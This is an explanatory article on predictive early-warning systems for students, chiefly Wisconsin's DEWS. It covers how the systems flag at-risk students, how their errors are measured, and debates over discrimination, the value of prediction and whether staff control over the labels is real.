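# Predictive early-warning systems for students: accuracy, unequal errors and human control

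## How student early-warning systems work

A student early-warning system uses school records to flag students at risk of a bad outcome, usually failing to finish high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* describes these systems as tools that predict a future outcome from a student's current outcomes and characteristics, such as test scores, attendance and demographics. Schools across the United States use them, colleges run similar ones, and some exist in Europe and Latin America.

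The software only flags students. A counselor, an administrator or a team of teachers usually then decides whether a flagged student needs help and what kind. Flags help or harm students mostly through what staff do with them, so evaluating these systems requires evidence about how staff respond as well as about the predictions.

### Origins and spread

In the early 2000s, American politicians of both parties became alarmed about a "dropout crisis" because so many young adults, especially in poor communities, had no high school diploma. In 2001 Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which increased the data that states collected on students, schools and districts. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces the boom in early-warning systems to this new data and to two 2007 studies, one in Chicago and one in Philadelphia.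 Both studies showed that low-income schools where most students were Black or Hispanic could identify likely dropouts from a few facts already in their files.

In 2005 researchers at the University of Chicago proposed a simple measure for ninth graders. A student was "on track" with at least five full course credits and no more than one semester failed in English, mathematics, science or social studies. Education Week (2005) reported that on-track freshmen were 3.5 times more likely than the rest to graduate in four years, and that the measure predicted graduation better than earlier test scores or family background did. Allensworth and Easton (2007), in *What Matters for Staying On-track and Graduating in Chicago Public High Schools*, then found that ninth-grade attendance predicted dropout better than eighth-grade test scores. A school can track absences and failed courses during the year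 and try to reduce them, which it can't do with family background. The Chicago district began a major effort of this kind in 2007, promoting the use of data so that teachers could step in before ninth graders fell too far behind, according to the UChicago Consortium.

This research produced the "ABC" indicators of attendance, behavior and coursework, which spread quickly. Education Week (2011) reported that the vast majority of state and district early-warning systems were only a year or two old. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of public high schools had one, according to a national survey by the U.S. Department of Education. Large high schools were somewhat more likely to have a system than small ones (58% against 48%), but adoption did not differ by poverty or graduation rate.

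A newer federal figure is higher, but it measures something slightly different, so the two percentages don't show a trend. In 2024–25, 62% of public schools used a "universal screening tool" to identify at-risk students from student-level data, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), a repost of findings from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The planned questionnaire, in NCES's *School Pulse Panel* (2024), lists "Early Warning Systems" first among other names for such tools. But the question went to elementary and middle schools as well as high schools, and a tool that screens for signs of poor mental health could also count.

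Many districts now also use early-warning systems to find the students most likely to become chronically absent, which usually means missing at least 10% of school days. Chronic absence rose steeply after the pandemic, and early-warning systems were the most common response to it in 2023–24 in a survey of 190 districts reported by K-12 Dive. Sparks (2024) reports in *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* that "a large majority" of districts nationwide have adopted the systems.

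### Checklists and machine-learned scores

The simplest systems are checklists. Someone chooses a few indicators and a cutoff for each, and the system flags any student who crosses a cutoff. Chicago's on-track rule works this way, as does the rule that flags students who miss 10% of school days, or 18 days in a 180-day year. A teacher can apply such a rule by hand, and a parent who thinks the count is wrong can dispute it.

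The cutoffs often have little evidence behind them. Wu, Weiland and Staines (2026), in *The Chronic(les) of Absenteeism Measurement*, call the 10% absence cutoff a commonly adopted convention without an empirical basis. They followed 8,891 Boston students from pre-kindergarten through eighth grade and looked for the absence rate that best separated students who later scored "Not Meeting Expectations" on a standardized test from those who did not. They compared cutoffs using Youden's J, the share of the low-scoring students a cutoff flags minus the share of other students it flags by mistake. The best cutoffs were 7–8% in the earliest grades and 3–6% in the later elementary and middle grades. A 4% cutoff would flag a student after about a week and a half of absences.

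This doesn't mean every school should lower its cutoff to 4%. Youden's J weights the two shares equally, but a school with one counselor and several hundred students may care much more about keeping the list short. The Boston study also predicted test scores, and a cutoff that works for those may not work for predicting graduation. Any cutoff trades missed students against false alarms, and the familiar one was not chosen by weighing one against the other.

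Most high schools with an early-warning system combine several indicators. In the Department of Education's survey, 92% of them collected attendance, 91% course grades and 79% discipline incidents. In total, 97% let more than one kind of data trigger help for a student, and the average school used six. The usual responses were a meeting of teachers and administrators, a meeting with parents, and a written plan for the student. The data was checked weekly in 44% of the schools and once a month or less often in 28%.

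A machine-learned system replaces the chosen cutoffs with a pattern from old records. The software takes past students whose outcomes are known, searches for the combination of facts that best separates graduates from non-graduates, and applies it to current students, giving each a risk score, such as an estimated probability of graduating on time. The method can pick up a student with several mild problems, none of which would cross a cutoff alone. But nobody can recompute the score by hand, and the number alone doesn't show a counselor why the student received it.

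In *Of Needles and Haystacks*, Jared Knowles, who designed Wisconsin's system, cites earlier research in which many common indicators did poorly at balancing correct identification of likely dropouts against false alarms. He used the same trade-off to choose among statistical models for the Wisconsin system, which needed no data beyond what the state already required schools to report.

### The systems now in use

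State education departments run some of the systems. Wisconsin had two: the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) and a sister system that predicted readiness for college and careers. The State of Michigan's *Michigan EWIMS Implementation Guide* sets out a procedure in which school staff start from a data tool, review and interpret what it shows, assign help, monitor the students and then evaluate the whole process. Nevada, by contrast, uses a graduation score to allocate school money.

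Some individual districts have built their own early-warning systems. The Value-Added Research Center's *VARC Early Warning Indicator Helps Milwaukee Address High School Dropout rates* (2013) describes an indicator for incoming ninth graders. University researchers built it with the Milwaukee schools from more than a decade of records, including 4.5 million transcript entries. The center warned of "a very real risk" that, without well-designed help, students would only continue to be labeled "at risk."

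Many districts buy a product instead. Panorama Education's sales page, *Early Warning System*, lists more than 2,000 districts and 15 million students, by the company's own count. The product has indicators for "At Risk" and "On Track" students. Free tools also exist, such as the Absence Forecast, which the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, released in July 2026. A district enters a student's monthly attendance from last year, grade level, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch and any absences so far this year, and the tool estimates the student's chance of chronic absence from 0 to 100%. According to Peetz Stephens (2026), in *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism*, the forecast is available before the school year starts, whereas a system that relies on current-year data has little to analyze until October. The tool runs on the district's own computer, so student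 records stay there.

Colleges often have "early alerts" that tell advisers when a student is struggling. Austin Community College in Texas is trying to go further. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that in fall 2026 the college began giving about 46,000 students a first version of a platform that combines data from across the college to spot needs early. The college's chancellor describes the goal as a shorter path from problem to help. Once a grade is entered, the student would get a notice with times and places for tutoring. Schools usually rely on an adviser to act before the student hears anything, but this plan would remove that step.

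Perdomo and colleagues cite a Dutch field experiment that gave early-warning predictions to student counselors in higher education. Sparks notes that researchers studying an early-warning system in Brazil are looking at whether students' relationships with classmates, relatives and adults at school, in addition to grades and absences, might help show who needs which kind of help.

### Wisconsin's system, step by step

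DEWS is the best documented of these systems. Wisconsin launched it in 2012, and when Knowles wrote, nearly 225,000 students in grades 6 through 9 received a prediction at the start and end of each school year. The state stopped supplying the data on October 12, 2023, and said it was evaluating the system's future. The description below covers how the system worked until then.

The model used more than 40 facts about each student, which Perdomo and colleagues list. Some cover the student's attendance, state test scores in reading and math, suspensions, changes of school and whether the student had repeated a grade. Others are personal characteristics, including race, gender, disability, family income (measured by eligibility for subsidized lunch) and command of English. A third set describes the student's classmates, for instance the size of the cohort, its average test scores and the percentage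 who are not White. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction spelled out the attendance, discipline, mobility and test data on its page for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, but mentioned only "a combination of student demographic attributes" for the rest. The department said these attributes were included to compare each student with the most similar group possible.

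Every year the state trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16. This lag is hard to avoid because eighth graders in spring 2016 were not due to graduate until spring 2020. Each model combined many decision trees, which repeatedly split students into groups by facts such as absences or test scores.

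The system estimated each student's probability of graduating on time, from 0 to 1, and showed it to staff as a score from 0 to 100. The state explained that a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with very similar data had graduated on time. A higher score therefore meant a lower risk of not graduating on time, although the phrase "risk score" might suggest the opposite.

The system attached a margin of error to each score. The margin could differ between students, but Perdomo and colleagues found that it was about 0.03 for the vast majority, so a counselor could not use it to tell which predictions were more reliable.

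The state set a threshold of 0.785 and gave each student one of three color-coded labels. The label was high risk if the score plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise.

Take three invented students, each with a margin of 0.03:

- A score of 0.74 gives a range from 0.71 to 0.77. All of it is below 0.785, so the student is high risk.
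- A score of 0.76 gives a range from 0.73 to 0.79. The threshold falls inside it, and the student is moderate risk.
- A score of 0.83 gives a range from 0.80 to 0.86, all above the threshold. This student is low risk.

With a constant margin, the rule reduces to two cutoffs, at 0.755 and 0.815. The first two students get different labels, though their predicted chances of graduating differ by two percentage points. The "high risk" student's predicted chance of graduating on time is about three in four. The data show no natural dividing line at 0.785. The department chose that threshold early on to put a suitable number of students in each category, and schools were free to use another. In a typical year, about 11% of students were high risk and 6% moderate.

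Next to the overall label, which came from a machine-learned model, DEWS showed staff separate ratings for attendance, behavior, mobility and test performance. Three of these ratings used fixed cutoffs. A student was rated high for attendance after more than 20 days absent in the previous year, for behavior after three or more days of suspension (or expulsion), and for mobility after more than one change of school. The overall score also used demographics and data about the school itself, so a counselor could in principle open the profile of a high-risk student and find none of the four ratings high.

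The scores and labels appeared on WISEdash, a state website that staff could choose whether to use. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. The share that used the scores carefully could be lower, because one visit was enough to download every score in a district and the login records do not show who read them afterwards. High school counselors were the main users, and they mostly used the labels to sort incoming ninth graders. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools look at high-risk students first and moderate-risk students next.

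It also called the score "a starting point for inquiry" and urged schools to combine it with more current local information. The advice was sound because the score was based on the previous year's records and missed things that teachers knew from seeing students every day. After the pandemic canceled state tests in spring 2020, the state used sixth-grade test results to calculate the next year's eighth-grade scores. Some students had too little data for a score, and the department reminded schools that these students could still be at risk.

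### Measuring a system's errors

An early-warning system can be wrong about a student in several ways, and the measures of these errors are easy to confuse. The ten students below are invented. D, E and F are the three from the worked example, and "flagged" means labeled high-risk.

| Student | Score | Flagged? | Graduated on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
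| C | 0.46 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 0.76 | No | Yes |
| F | 0.83 | No | No |
| G | 0.93 | No | Yes |
| H | 0.94 | No | Yes |
| I | 0.96 | No | Yes |
| J | 0.98 | No | Yes |

The **false positive rate** is the share of on-time graduates whom the system had flagged. Seven students graduated on time, and the system had flagged two of them (B and D), so the rate is 2/7, or 29%.

The **false discovery rate** is the share of flagged students who graduate on time anyway. Two of the four flagged students did, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

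The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count students who were wrongly flagged, but the first is a share of all students who graduate and the second is a share of all students flagged. When most students graduate, the two rates can be very far apart. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students graduate on time, which is roughly Wisconsin's rate. A system wrongly flags 90 of them and correctly flags 60 of the 100 who do not graduate on time. Its false positive rate is only 10%, but 90 of the 150 students on the counselor's list will graduate on time, so its false discovery rate is 60%.

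**AUC** (short for "area under the curve") depends only on how the model ranks students, not on which students it flags. It is the chance that the model ranks a random non-graduate as riskier than a random graduate. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has three non-graduates and seven graduates, which makes 21 pairs. A has a lower score than all seven graduates, C than six of them, and F than four. The model therefore ranks 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.81.

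**Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates that then occur. The four flagged students have an average score of 0.50, and half of them graduated, so the prediction matched exactly. The other six average 0.90, and five of them graduated (83%), a little below the prediction. With so few students, these results could easily be due to chance, and a real test of calibration needs thousands.

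A model can rank students well and still be badly calibrated. Subtracting 0.20 from every score in the table doesn't change the students' order, so the AUC is still 0.81. But every student now looks less likely to graduate, and if the threshold stays at 0.785, eight of the ten get a high-risk label, including five who will graduate. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar problem in Wisconsin, where DEWS scores put students in roughly the right order but understated their chances of graduating.

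Developers often quote accuracy, the percentage of students classified correctly, but it is probably the least useful measure. The system in the table classified seven of the ten students correctly, and a system that flagged nobody would also have been right about seven. In tests, the Absence Forecast was right 88–92% of the time about who would become chronically absent, but readers can't judge that figure without knowing how many students in the test data were chronically absent and how many of those the tool found.

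### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Staff can act on the machine's mistakes, as when a counselor moves student D out of an advanced class because of the label alone. They can also overlook what the machine does not flag. Student F had a low-risk label and did not graduate, and a counselor who worked only from the list of flagged students would never have talked to F. Following a correct label is sensible, so agreeing with a system does not prove that staff are biased. To judge that, one has to know how reliable the labels are and what else the staff knew.

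The opposite error, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, is to discount a machine's advice when it deserves attention. A counselor who remembers several false alarms from last year may skip this year's list and miss A and C.

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. A counselor might accept a high-risk label for a student from a poor family but dismiss the same label for a doctor's child. This is harder to detect than the other two errors because a counselor who follows half the labels may look balanced on average. The pattern appears only when a researcher checks which labels the counselor followed.

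These terms describe how a person uses a prediction, whereas nominal human control describes a situation in which the person has formal authority over a decision but lacks the information, time or power to change it. For example, a counselor who may set aside any label has little real control if the list has eighty names, the meeting lasts an hour and the screen doesn't explain the scores.

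## Four views of early-warning systems

Arguments about early-warning systems often conflate several disagreements. Defenders want schools to flag students early and leave the decision to staff. Civil rights critics say the labels discriminate. Some researchers think a lack of prediction was never schools' problem, and some critics of government algorithms doubt that staff can overrule a label they cannot check. These positions rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

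### Flag early and let staff decide

The case for early flags begins with the fact that school counselors have too many students to follow closely. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the school-software company Infinite Campus, cites a load of about 430 students per counselor. As a result, counselors' attention tends to go to students who are already failing or in trouble.

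A school that waits for visible failure may act too late, after several years in which it could have helped. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a leaflet for schools, about 6,000 students drop out of the state's public schools each year. Most of them leave in 11th or 12th grade, but they typically show warning signs in the middle grades.

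Jared Knowles, the designer of DEWS, thinks the most valuable flags are the ones that would surprise a school. He points out in *On Early Warning Systems in Education* that low performers make up most of the dropouts in many schools, but the schools have often spotted them already and are helping them. A checklist that picks out only these students takes staff time and adds nothing. In his view, a true early-warning system also finds students who are unlikely to graduate and whom nobody is helping yet. A probability is also more useful than a yes-or-no flag because it lets a school match its response to the degree of risk.

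Some evidence suggests that DEWS found students whom schools had missed. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, report that the DEWS lists and the schools' own lists each included some students who were not on the other. The difference suggests that the lists drew on different information, which the case for DEWS requires, but it doesn't show which list was right. The state's list also cost schools almost nothing, so staff could spend the time they saved on helping students.

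Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Schools have too little help to give it to everyone.
2. Help works better before a student is visibly failing.
3. A model can find some at-risk students whom staff would miss, or find them sooner.
4. A false alarm costs little, because it leads only to a conversation or some extra help for a student who didn't need it.
5. Staff know things about students that the model doesn't, and they can set aside a label that looks wrong.

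*Of Needles and Haystacks*, Knowles's 2015 paper on the design of DEWS, defends accepting 25 false alarms for each dropout found, on the view that false alarms do little harm. A list with that ratio would have a false discovery rate of 25/26, or 96%. That rate would be indefensible if the list were used to judge 26 children, but it is much easier to defend if the list is used to plan 26 conversations, one of which might keep a student in school.

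A little algebra shows what the ratio commits a school to. Let *r* be the chance that a student will not graduate on time, *B* the benefit of flagging a student who would otherwise not graduate, and *C* the cost of flagging one who would have graduated anyway. Flagging a student is worthwhile on average when

*r* × *B* > (1 − *r*) × *C*

If *B* is 25 times *C*, this holds whenever *r* is above 1/26, or about 4%. A school that took the ratio literally would flag every student whose chance of graduating was below about 96%. Wisconsin flagged far fewer students. At the state's threshold of 0.785, *r* is 0.215, and flagging is worthwhile if *B* is more than about 3.7 times *C*. The ratio needed is somewhat higher in practice, because DEWS understated students' chances of graduating, but defending the Wisconsin labels still requires a much weaker claim than 25 to one. Any defense must also assume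 that *B* is positive and *C* is small.

Wisconsin's reply to the charge of racism rests on the same assumption. In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported for The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, on the state's use of race and income to label students. In a statement that PBS Wisconsin quoted, the department said that DEWS used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present" and to direct support to students who might need it. On this reasoning, a high-risk label gives a student a claim to the school's help. If Black students are less likely to graduate on time, a system that left them off the list would direct that help to other students. In its leaflet, the department compares the label to a car's "check engine" light, a signal to take a closer look, and concedes that not all flagged students will drop out or graduate late.

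Robert Balfanz, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who led the 2007 Philadelphia study, has worked on a version of early warning in which the software matters less. The American Institutes for Research (AIR) draws on his work in its guides to EWIMS, the procedure that Michigan also uses. In AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024), the school team that assigns help also monitors each student's progress. This offers some protection against false alarms, because a team that meets regularly can notice that a flagged student is doing fine.

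AIR's *EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2020) has schools flag students for things that can change, such as attendance, behavior and course grades, and not for poverty or a single-parent home. Defenders of early warning therefore disagree about using background factors, the feature of DEWS that drew the most anger.

They are also more cautious about results than their critics sometimes suggest. Perdomo and colleagues quote Balfanz and a colleague, who judged in 2019 that the evidence was "promising but not fully confirmed." Knowles writes that an early-warning system alone will not improve outcomes and only gives schools more time to make changes. Their case therefore supports flagging students mainly in schools that have something useful to offer them.

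### The labels discriminate

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at Cudahy High School outside Milwaukee, first heard of DEWS from Feathers. In their account for The Markup, both said they were shocked that the state used race to predict who would graduate. Newton wrote that the words "high risk" do not motivate a struggling student, and that schools should help with what students lack, such as a home, instead of predicting failure. Townsend wanted the state to use the same statistics to improve schools like the ones she had attended on Milwaukee's north side.

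Newton, who was working three jobs while taking advanced classes and leading the school's Black Student Union, offered his and Townsend's success as proof that the algorithm was wrong. Their success doesn't prove this, because most students with a score of 0.7 should graduate if the score is accurate. His objection is stronger as an argument about what a state should be allowed to conclude about a child from facts the child had no part in.

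A model trained on past students learns, among other things, which groups schools have served badly. DEWS used race, family income and the makeup of a student's class, so two students with the same attendance, test scores and discipline record could receive different predictions. Schools and neighborhoods helped cause the gaps between groups in past graduation rates. Labeling a twelve-year-old on this basis treats those gaps as a fact about the child. This can happen without anyone intending it. Greater accuracy does not solve the problem, because a model can become more accurate by reproducing past inequality more closely.

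Critics also argue that a high-risk label can harm students by changing how adults treat them, and so help make itself true. A teacher who sees the label expects less of the student and so offers less, perhaps an easier class or less patience. The student learns less, or senses the low expectation and stops trying. When the student then fails, the failure seems to confirm the label. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought instead to be a "self-negating prophecy," one that prompts enough help to make itself false.

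Townsend says her grades went up and down in 2022–23, and her counselor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement (AP) classes, which are college-level courses taught in high school. Newton and her parents encouraged her to try anyway. She enrolled in AP literature and psychology and was enjoying both. Her story shows how easily a cautious prediction can close off an opportunity, and that counselors make such predictions without any software. It isn't evidence of harm from a label, because she doesn't connect the counselor's advice with DEWS.

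In guidance on dropout prevention, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction listed "fears of stigma, tracking or labeling" among the barriers to identifying students at risk. ("Tracking" means sorting students into higher and lower course levels.) It listed data systems and more staff training as remedies. The department treated these fears as an obstacle to using the system, whereas the critics think they may be justified.

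The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in technology, has turned the objection into a legal argument. Its report on students' civil rights, *Late Applications* (Woelfel, Aboulafia and colleagues, 2023), uses the Wisconsin case as one of its examples. Kristin Woelfel explained the reasoning to García Mathewson in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. When an American government body treats people differently by race, the use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Although preventing dropout seems to be such an interest, the state can hardly defend using race for that purpose if the labels do not prevent dropout. Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that the high-risk label had no effect on graduation.

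On this argument, whether DEWS discriminates unlawfully depends partly on whether it works. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly told García Mathewson that stigma without a demonstrable benefit to students could be a civil rights violation. A system that clearly raised graduation rates would be much harder to challenge on these grounds, though Newton would presumably still object to it.

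In a coalition letter to the federal government, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) gave predictive analytics as an example of technology that could involve disparate treatment. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, either through a neutral policy that officials apply unequally or through a policy that explicitly targets a protected group. It is a more serious charge than disparate impact, which does not require intent. A state that removed race from its model would weaken the charge of disparate treatment but could still face one of disparate impact, because suspensions and family income differ by race. According to the letter, 58% of teachers reported that their school had a predictive analytics system.

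### Prediction is not what schools lack

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to reducing dropout in Wisconsin is limited access to well-resourced schools and neighborhoods, rather than difficulty identifying individual students. They report that five schools account for ten percent of the state's dropouts, and that dropout is most common in urban, working-class districts whose students are mostly Black or Hispanic. Wisconsin could find these places without a predictive model. Raising the five schools to the state's average graduation rate would noticeably improve the statewide rate.

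They propose directing help by school and district, which they argue would select students about as well as individual scores do. This would be cheaper, because the state would not need detailed records on each child. It would also be easier to justify to families, who would not have to interpret an "individual probability of dropout" that points to no particular remedy. Help could also start when children enroll, because the facts about a school or district are already known, while most early-warning systems make no prediction before fifth or sixth grade.

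Perdomo and colleagues say their argument holds even if the individual scores are highly accurate. But it depends on Wisconsin's segregation, and they warn against applying it to a place such as New York City without further study. It also assumes that the available help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. A defender of individual flags could reasonably reject that assumption, because tutoring does little for a student who misses school to look after a sibling. But a counselor can't tell from a risk score whether a student needs tutoring or is missing school to look after a sibling.

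*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related conclusion about a much wider class of systems. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals, then using the predictions to make decisions about them. Chicago's on-track rule falls outside this definition because it involves no machine learning. DEWS fits less closely than an automatic system would, because staff could combine the score with other things they knew. The critique applies more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight in detail, including EAB Navigate, a product that colleges use to identify students at risk of dropping out.

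Their central objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a model correctly predicts that two students will leave school, one because she plans to move to another city and the other because he is failing his classes. Both students have the same score, but an effort to prevent dropout would help him much more than her.

Some problems need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who defend the use of machine learning in policy, give the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know only whether it will rain. The umbrella doesn't change the weather, and everybody knows what it is for. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem this simple. A school is trying to change the outcome it predicts, and it often doesn't know which kind of help would work.

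Tutoring the students at highest risk may not produce the most graduates. In an invented example, tutoring raises one student's chance of graduating on time from 30% to 32% and another's from 65% to 80%. Without tutoring, both fall well below Wisconsin's threshold. A counselor who has one tutoring place and starts with the highest risk will give it to the first student, which adds 0.02 graduates on average. Giving it to the second would add 0.15. To choose well, the counselor would need to know how much tutoring changes each student's chances, which the risk score doesn't measure.

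Old records can also mislead because they reflect the help that people were already getting. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that predicted asthma patients were less likely to be readmitted. Those patients did better because hospitals often sent them to intensive care. Similarly, a model trained in a district that already helps its most absent students could underestimate the danger of absence.

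The paper sets out six more objections. The outcome a model predicts may be a poor stand-in for what people care about. Among the colleges that use Navigate, some predict enrollment the next fall, while others predict graduation within four years or graduation at any time. The students in the old records may differ from the current ones. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. When groups have different graduation rates, a calibrated system cannot also give them equal false positive rates. People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Finally, people change their behavior in response to a measure, so it stops measuring what it used to.

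For Navigate, Wang and colleagues had concrete evidence on only two of the seven objections, the lack of any way to contest a prediction and the distorted behavior. Their evidence on the other five was partial or circumstantial. As examples of distorted behavior, they report that Mount St. Mary's University used dropout predictions to remove students early and protect its graduation rate, and that other colleges pushed students, especially Black students, out of science and mathematics and into majors with lower dropout rates. A false alarm at such a college can seriously harm a student, so Knowles's trade-off works only where a flag reliably leads to help.

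Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer or agency shows otherwise. At a minimum, a system has to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised. They ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people have no alternative and when the consequences are severe. They ask for less when a system provides an opportunity instead of imposing a burden. A public school's early-warning system needs more justification because the state runs it and students can't opt out, but less if it is used to offer extra tutoring, which is an opportunity. The same risk label would need much stronger justification if a school used it to keep students out of advanced classes.

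They suggest alternatives including simple rules that the public can debate, increasing the supply of whatever is scarce, and partial lotteries. In a school, a partial lottery might mean drawing lots for tutoring places among all students with more than a set number of absences. Unlike a ranking by risk, a lottery would let the school compare the students who won a place with those who didn't and learn whether the tutoring works. Several of the same researchers, with Perdomo and others, also wrote a working paper (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) that treats the gap between prediction and intervention as a general problem for automated decision systems.

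Defenders accept much of this criticism. Clune and Knowles describe an unpublished study of Wisconsin middle school principals, which found that the link between DEWS and help for students was weaker than it could be. They concluded that the state should strengthen the link through training, a network of participating schools and research on which kinds of help suit which students. Perdomo and colleagues would rather spend money on struggling schools directly. Both sides agree that help is lacking, but they disagree about whether identifying individual students is a good place to start.

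### Staff control is nominal

An agency can respond to complaints about early-warning systems by saying that staff make the final decision. This implies that a person will catch wrong predictions, and that the school is responsible if something goes badly, not the state or the company that built the model. Critics think both answers fail because staff can't check the predictions they receive. Ben Green, who reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, makes this argument about such policies in general.

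To correct a wrong label, a counselor needs a reason to doubt it. That reason can come from an explanation of the score or from relevant information that the model did not include, and the counselor needs time to check the label against it. Where staff have neither an explanation nor such information, wrong labels stand. The promise of human review still allows the agency to release a tool that it would not dare to run unsupervised. Parents will blame the counselor for following a wrong label or ignoring a correct one.

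Some support for this comes from people who favor the systems. Knowles concedes that the results of machine learning "are not intuitive to school staff" and that the right response to a flag is therefore less clear. He wants analysts to explain the predictions better and to ask where they conflict with what educators observe. According to García Mathewson, The Markup's reporting showed that Wisconsin educators had no proper training in understanding the labels and responding to them.

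Experience could not easily fill the gap either. A counselor who reads a label at the start of ninth grade doesn't find out whether it was right until almost four years later, and by then the student may have changed schools. People learn to distrust bad weather forecasts because they see the weather the next day, but school staff get hardly any feedback of that kind.

Whether they lack time is less certain. A high school counselor with 430 students spread evenly over four grades has about 108 ninth graders. At Wisconsin's usual rates, 12 of them would be labeled high risk and 6 moderate risk. Spending half an hour on each of these 18 students would take nine hours, which is manageable at the start of a school year. But dropout is concentrated in a few schools. If half of the ninth graders at such a school were labeled high or moderate risk, the same review would take 27 hours, and the counselor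 would probably have more emergencies to deal with. Careful review is thus likely to be hardest in the schools where dropout is most common.

Relying on human correction also poses a dilemma, because staff who know their students well enough to tell which labels are wrong seem to have little need of the labels, while staff who don't can't correct the errors. The best reply is that checking whether a flagged student needs help is easier than picking out that student unprompted. A counselor might never have singled out a quiet student with slowly rising absences, yet could find out in one conversation whether something was wrong. This reply is convincing for students the model flags, but not for those it misses, because nothing prompts the counselor to check on them.

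Clune and Knowles write that the state of Wisconsin could supply data, guidance and some training, but had no rewards or penalties to offer and no money to implement the system well. Its policy often had just enough power, they write, to reach "the desk of a school administrator." They see this as a weakness to repair. A critic would add that the state had already made the important choices by then, including which facts about students to use and where to set the default threshold. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about purchased systems, whose buyers often don't notice that they are handing policy decisions to the developer.

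Students are even less able than staff to check a prediction, because they may not know the system exists. Townsend and Newton did not know about DEWS until a journalist told them. Wang and colleagues found that many students whose colleges used Navigate were also unaware of it.

The argument is limited in Wisconsin because schools could ignore DEWS entirely, and about a third of districts did not use it regularly. This gave schools real power that a caseworker who must process every alert from a benefits system lacks. But a counselor who can ignore all the labels still may not be able to tell which ones are wrong.

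### Where the views are compatible and where they part

The three critical positions are compatible, and they support one another in places. Woelfel's legal argument depends on the premise that the labels have no proven benefit, which comes from researchers mainly interested in where to direct help. Venzke favors aggregate data because it protects privacy and civil rights, while Perdomo and colleagues favor it because it is simpler and, in Wisconsin, works about as well.

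Much of the criticism is also compatible with some kind of early warning. A district could flag students only for absences and failed courses, guarantee tutoring to everyone it flags, tell families why, and give staff time to review each case. Defenders would consider this early warning done properly. Most of the objections to DEWS would not apply to it, although critics could fairly ask how many districts can afford it.

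Critics who call the labels discriminatory say that *C* in the inequality above is larger than defenders admit, because it includes stigma and lower expectations, and that some groups bear more of it. Researchers who doubt the value of prediction say that *B* is small, or at least that individual scores add little to it. Those who call human control nominal say that defenders can't count on staff to keep *C* low by catching errors.

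A critic who says that nobody uses an early-warning system can't also argue strongly that it stigmatizes students through their teachers. A label can lower a teacher's expectations only if the teacher sees it and believes it. If staff mostly ignore the labels, both the harm and the benefit shrink.

The four positions come apart on five points that evidence can address:

1. How accurate the predictions are. Nobody seriously disputes that students with high-risk labels graduate on time less often than other students. The dispute is over how much a label tells staff about an individual student beyond what they could learn from grades and absences, or from the school's own graduation rate.
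2. Whether the errors fall unequally on different groups. Which error does the damage depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to stigma, the victims are students whom the system wrongly flags. If it leads to help, they are students whom the system wrongly passes over. One and the same difference between groups can therefore count as a burden on either group.
3. Whether flagged students do better. Defenders need the answer to be yes, at least where schools have help to give. A clear yes would also undercut much of the legal case against the labels and the claim that prediction adds little. An effect near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff ignored the labels, that the help didn't work, or that help and stigma canceled out.
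4. How staff respond to the labels. Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence are all possible, and responses also differ between schools. Clausen et al. (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for dropout prevention*, found that schools used Montana's system more intensively where officials had a vision for it and thought it valuable.
5. Whether staff control is real. The number of labels that staff overrule can't settle this. A counselor who rejects half of them may be guessing, and one who accepts them all may have checked each one. What matters is whether the counselor had the information, time and power to reach a different decision when the label was wrong.

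## How accurate the predictions are

Perdomo and colleagues compared Wisconsin's early predictions for eighth graders with what happened to about 215,000 students in four cohorts. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. High-risk students were therefore about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to graduate on time. That is a considerable achievement for a forecast made four years ahead from routine records.

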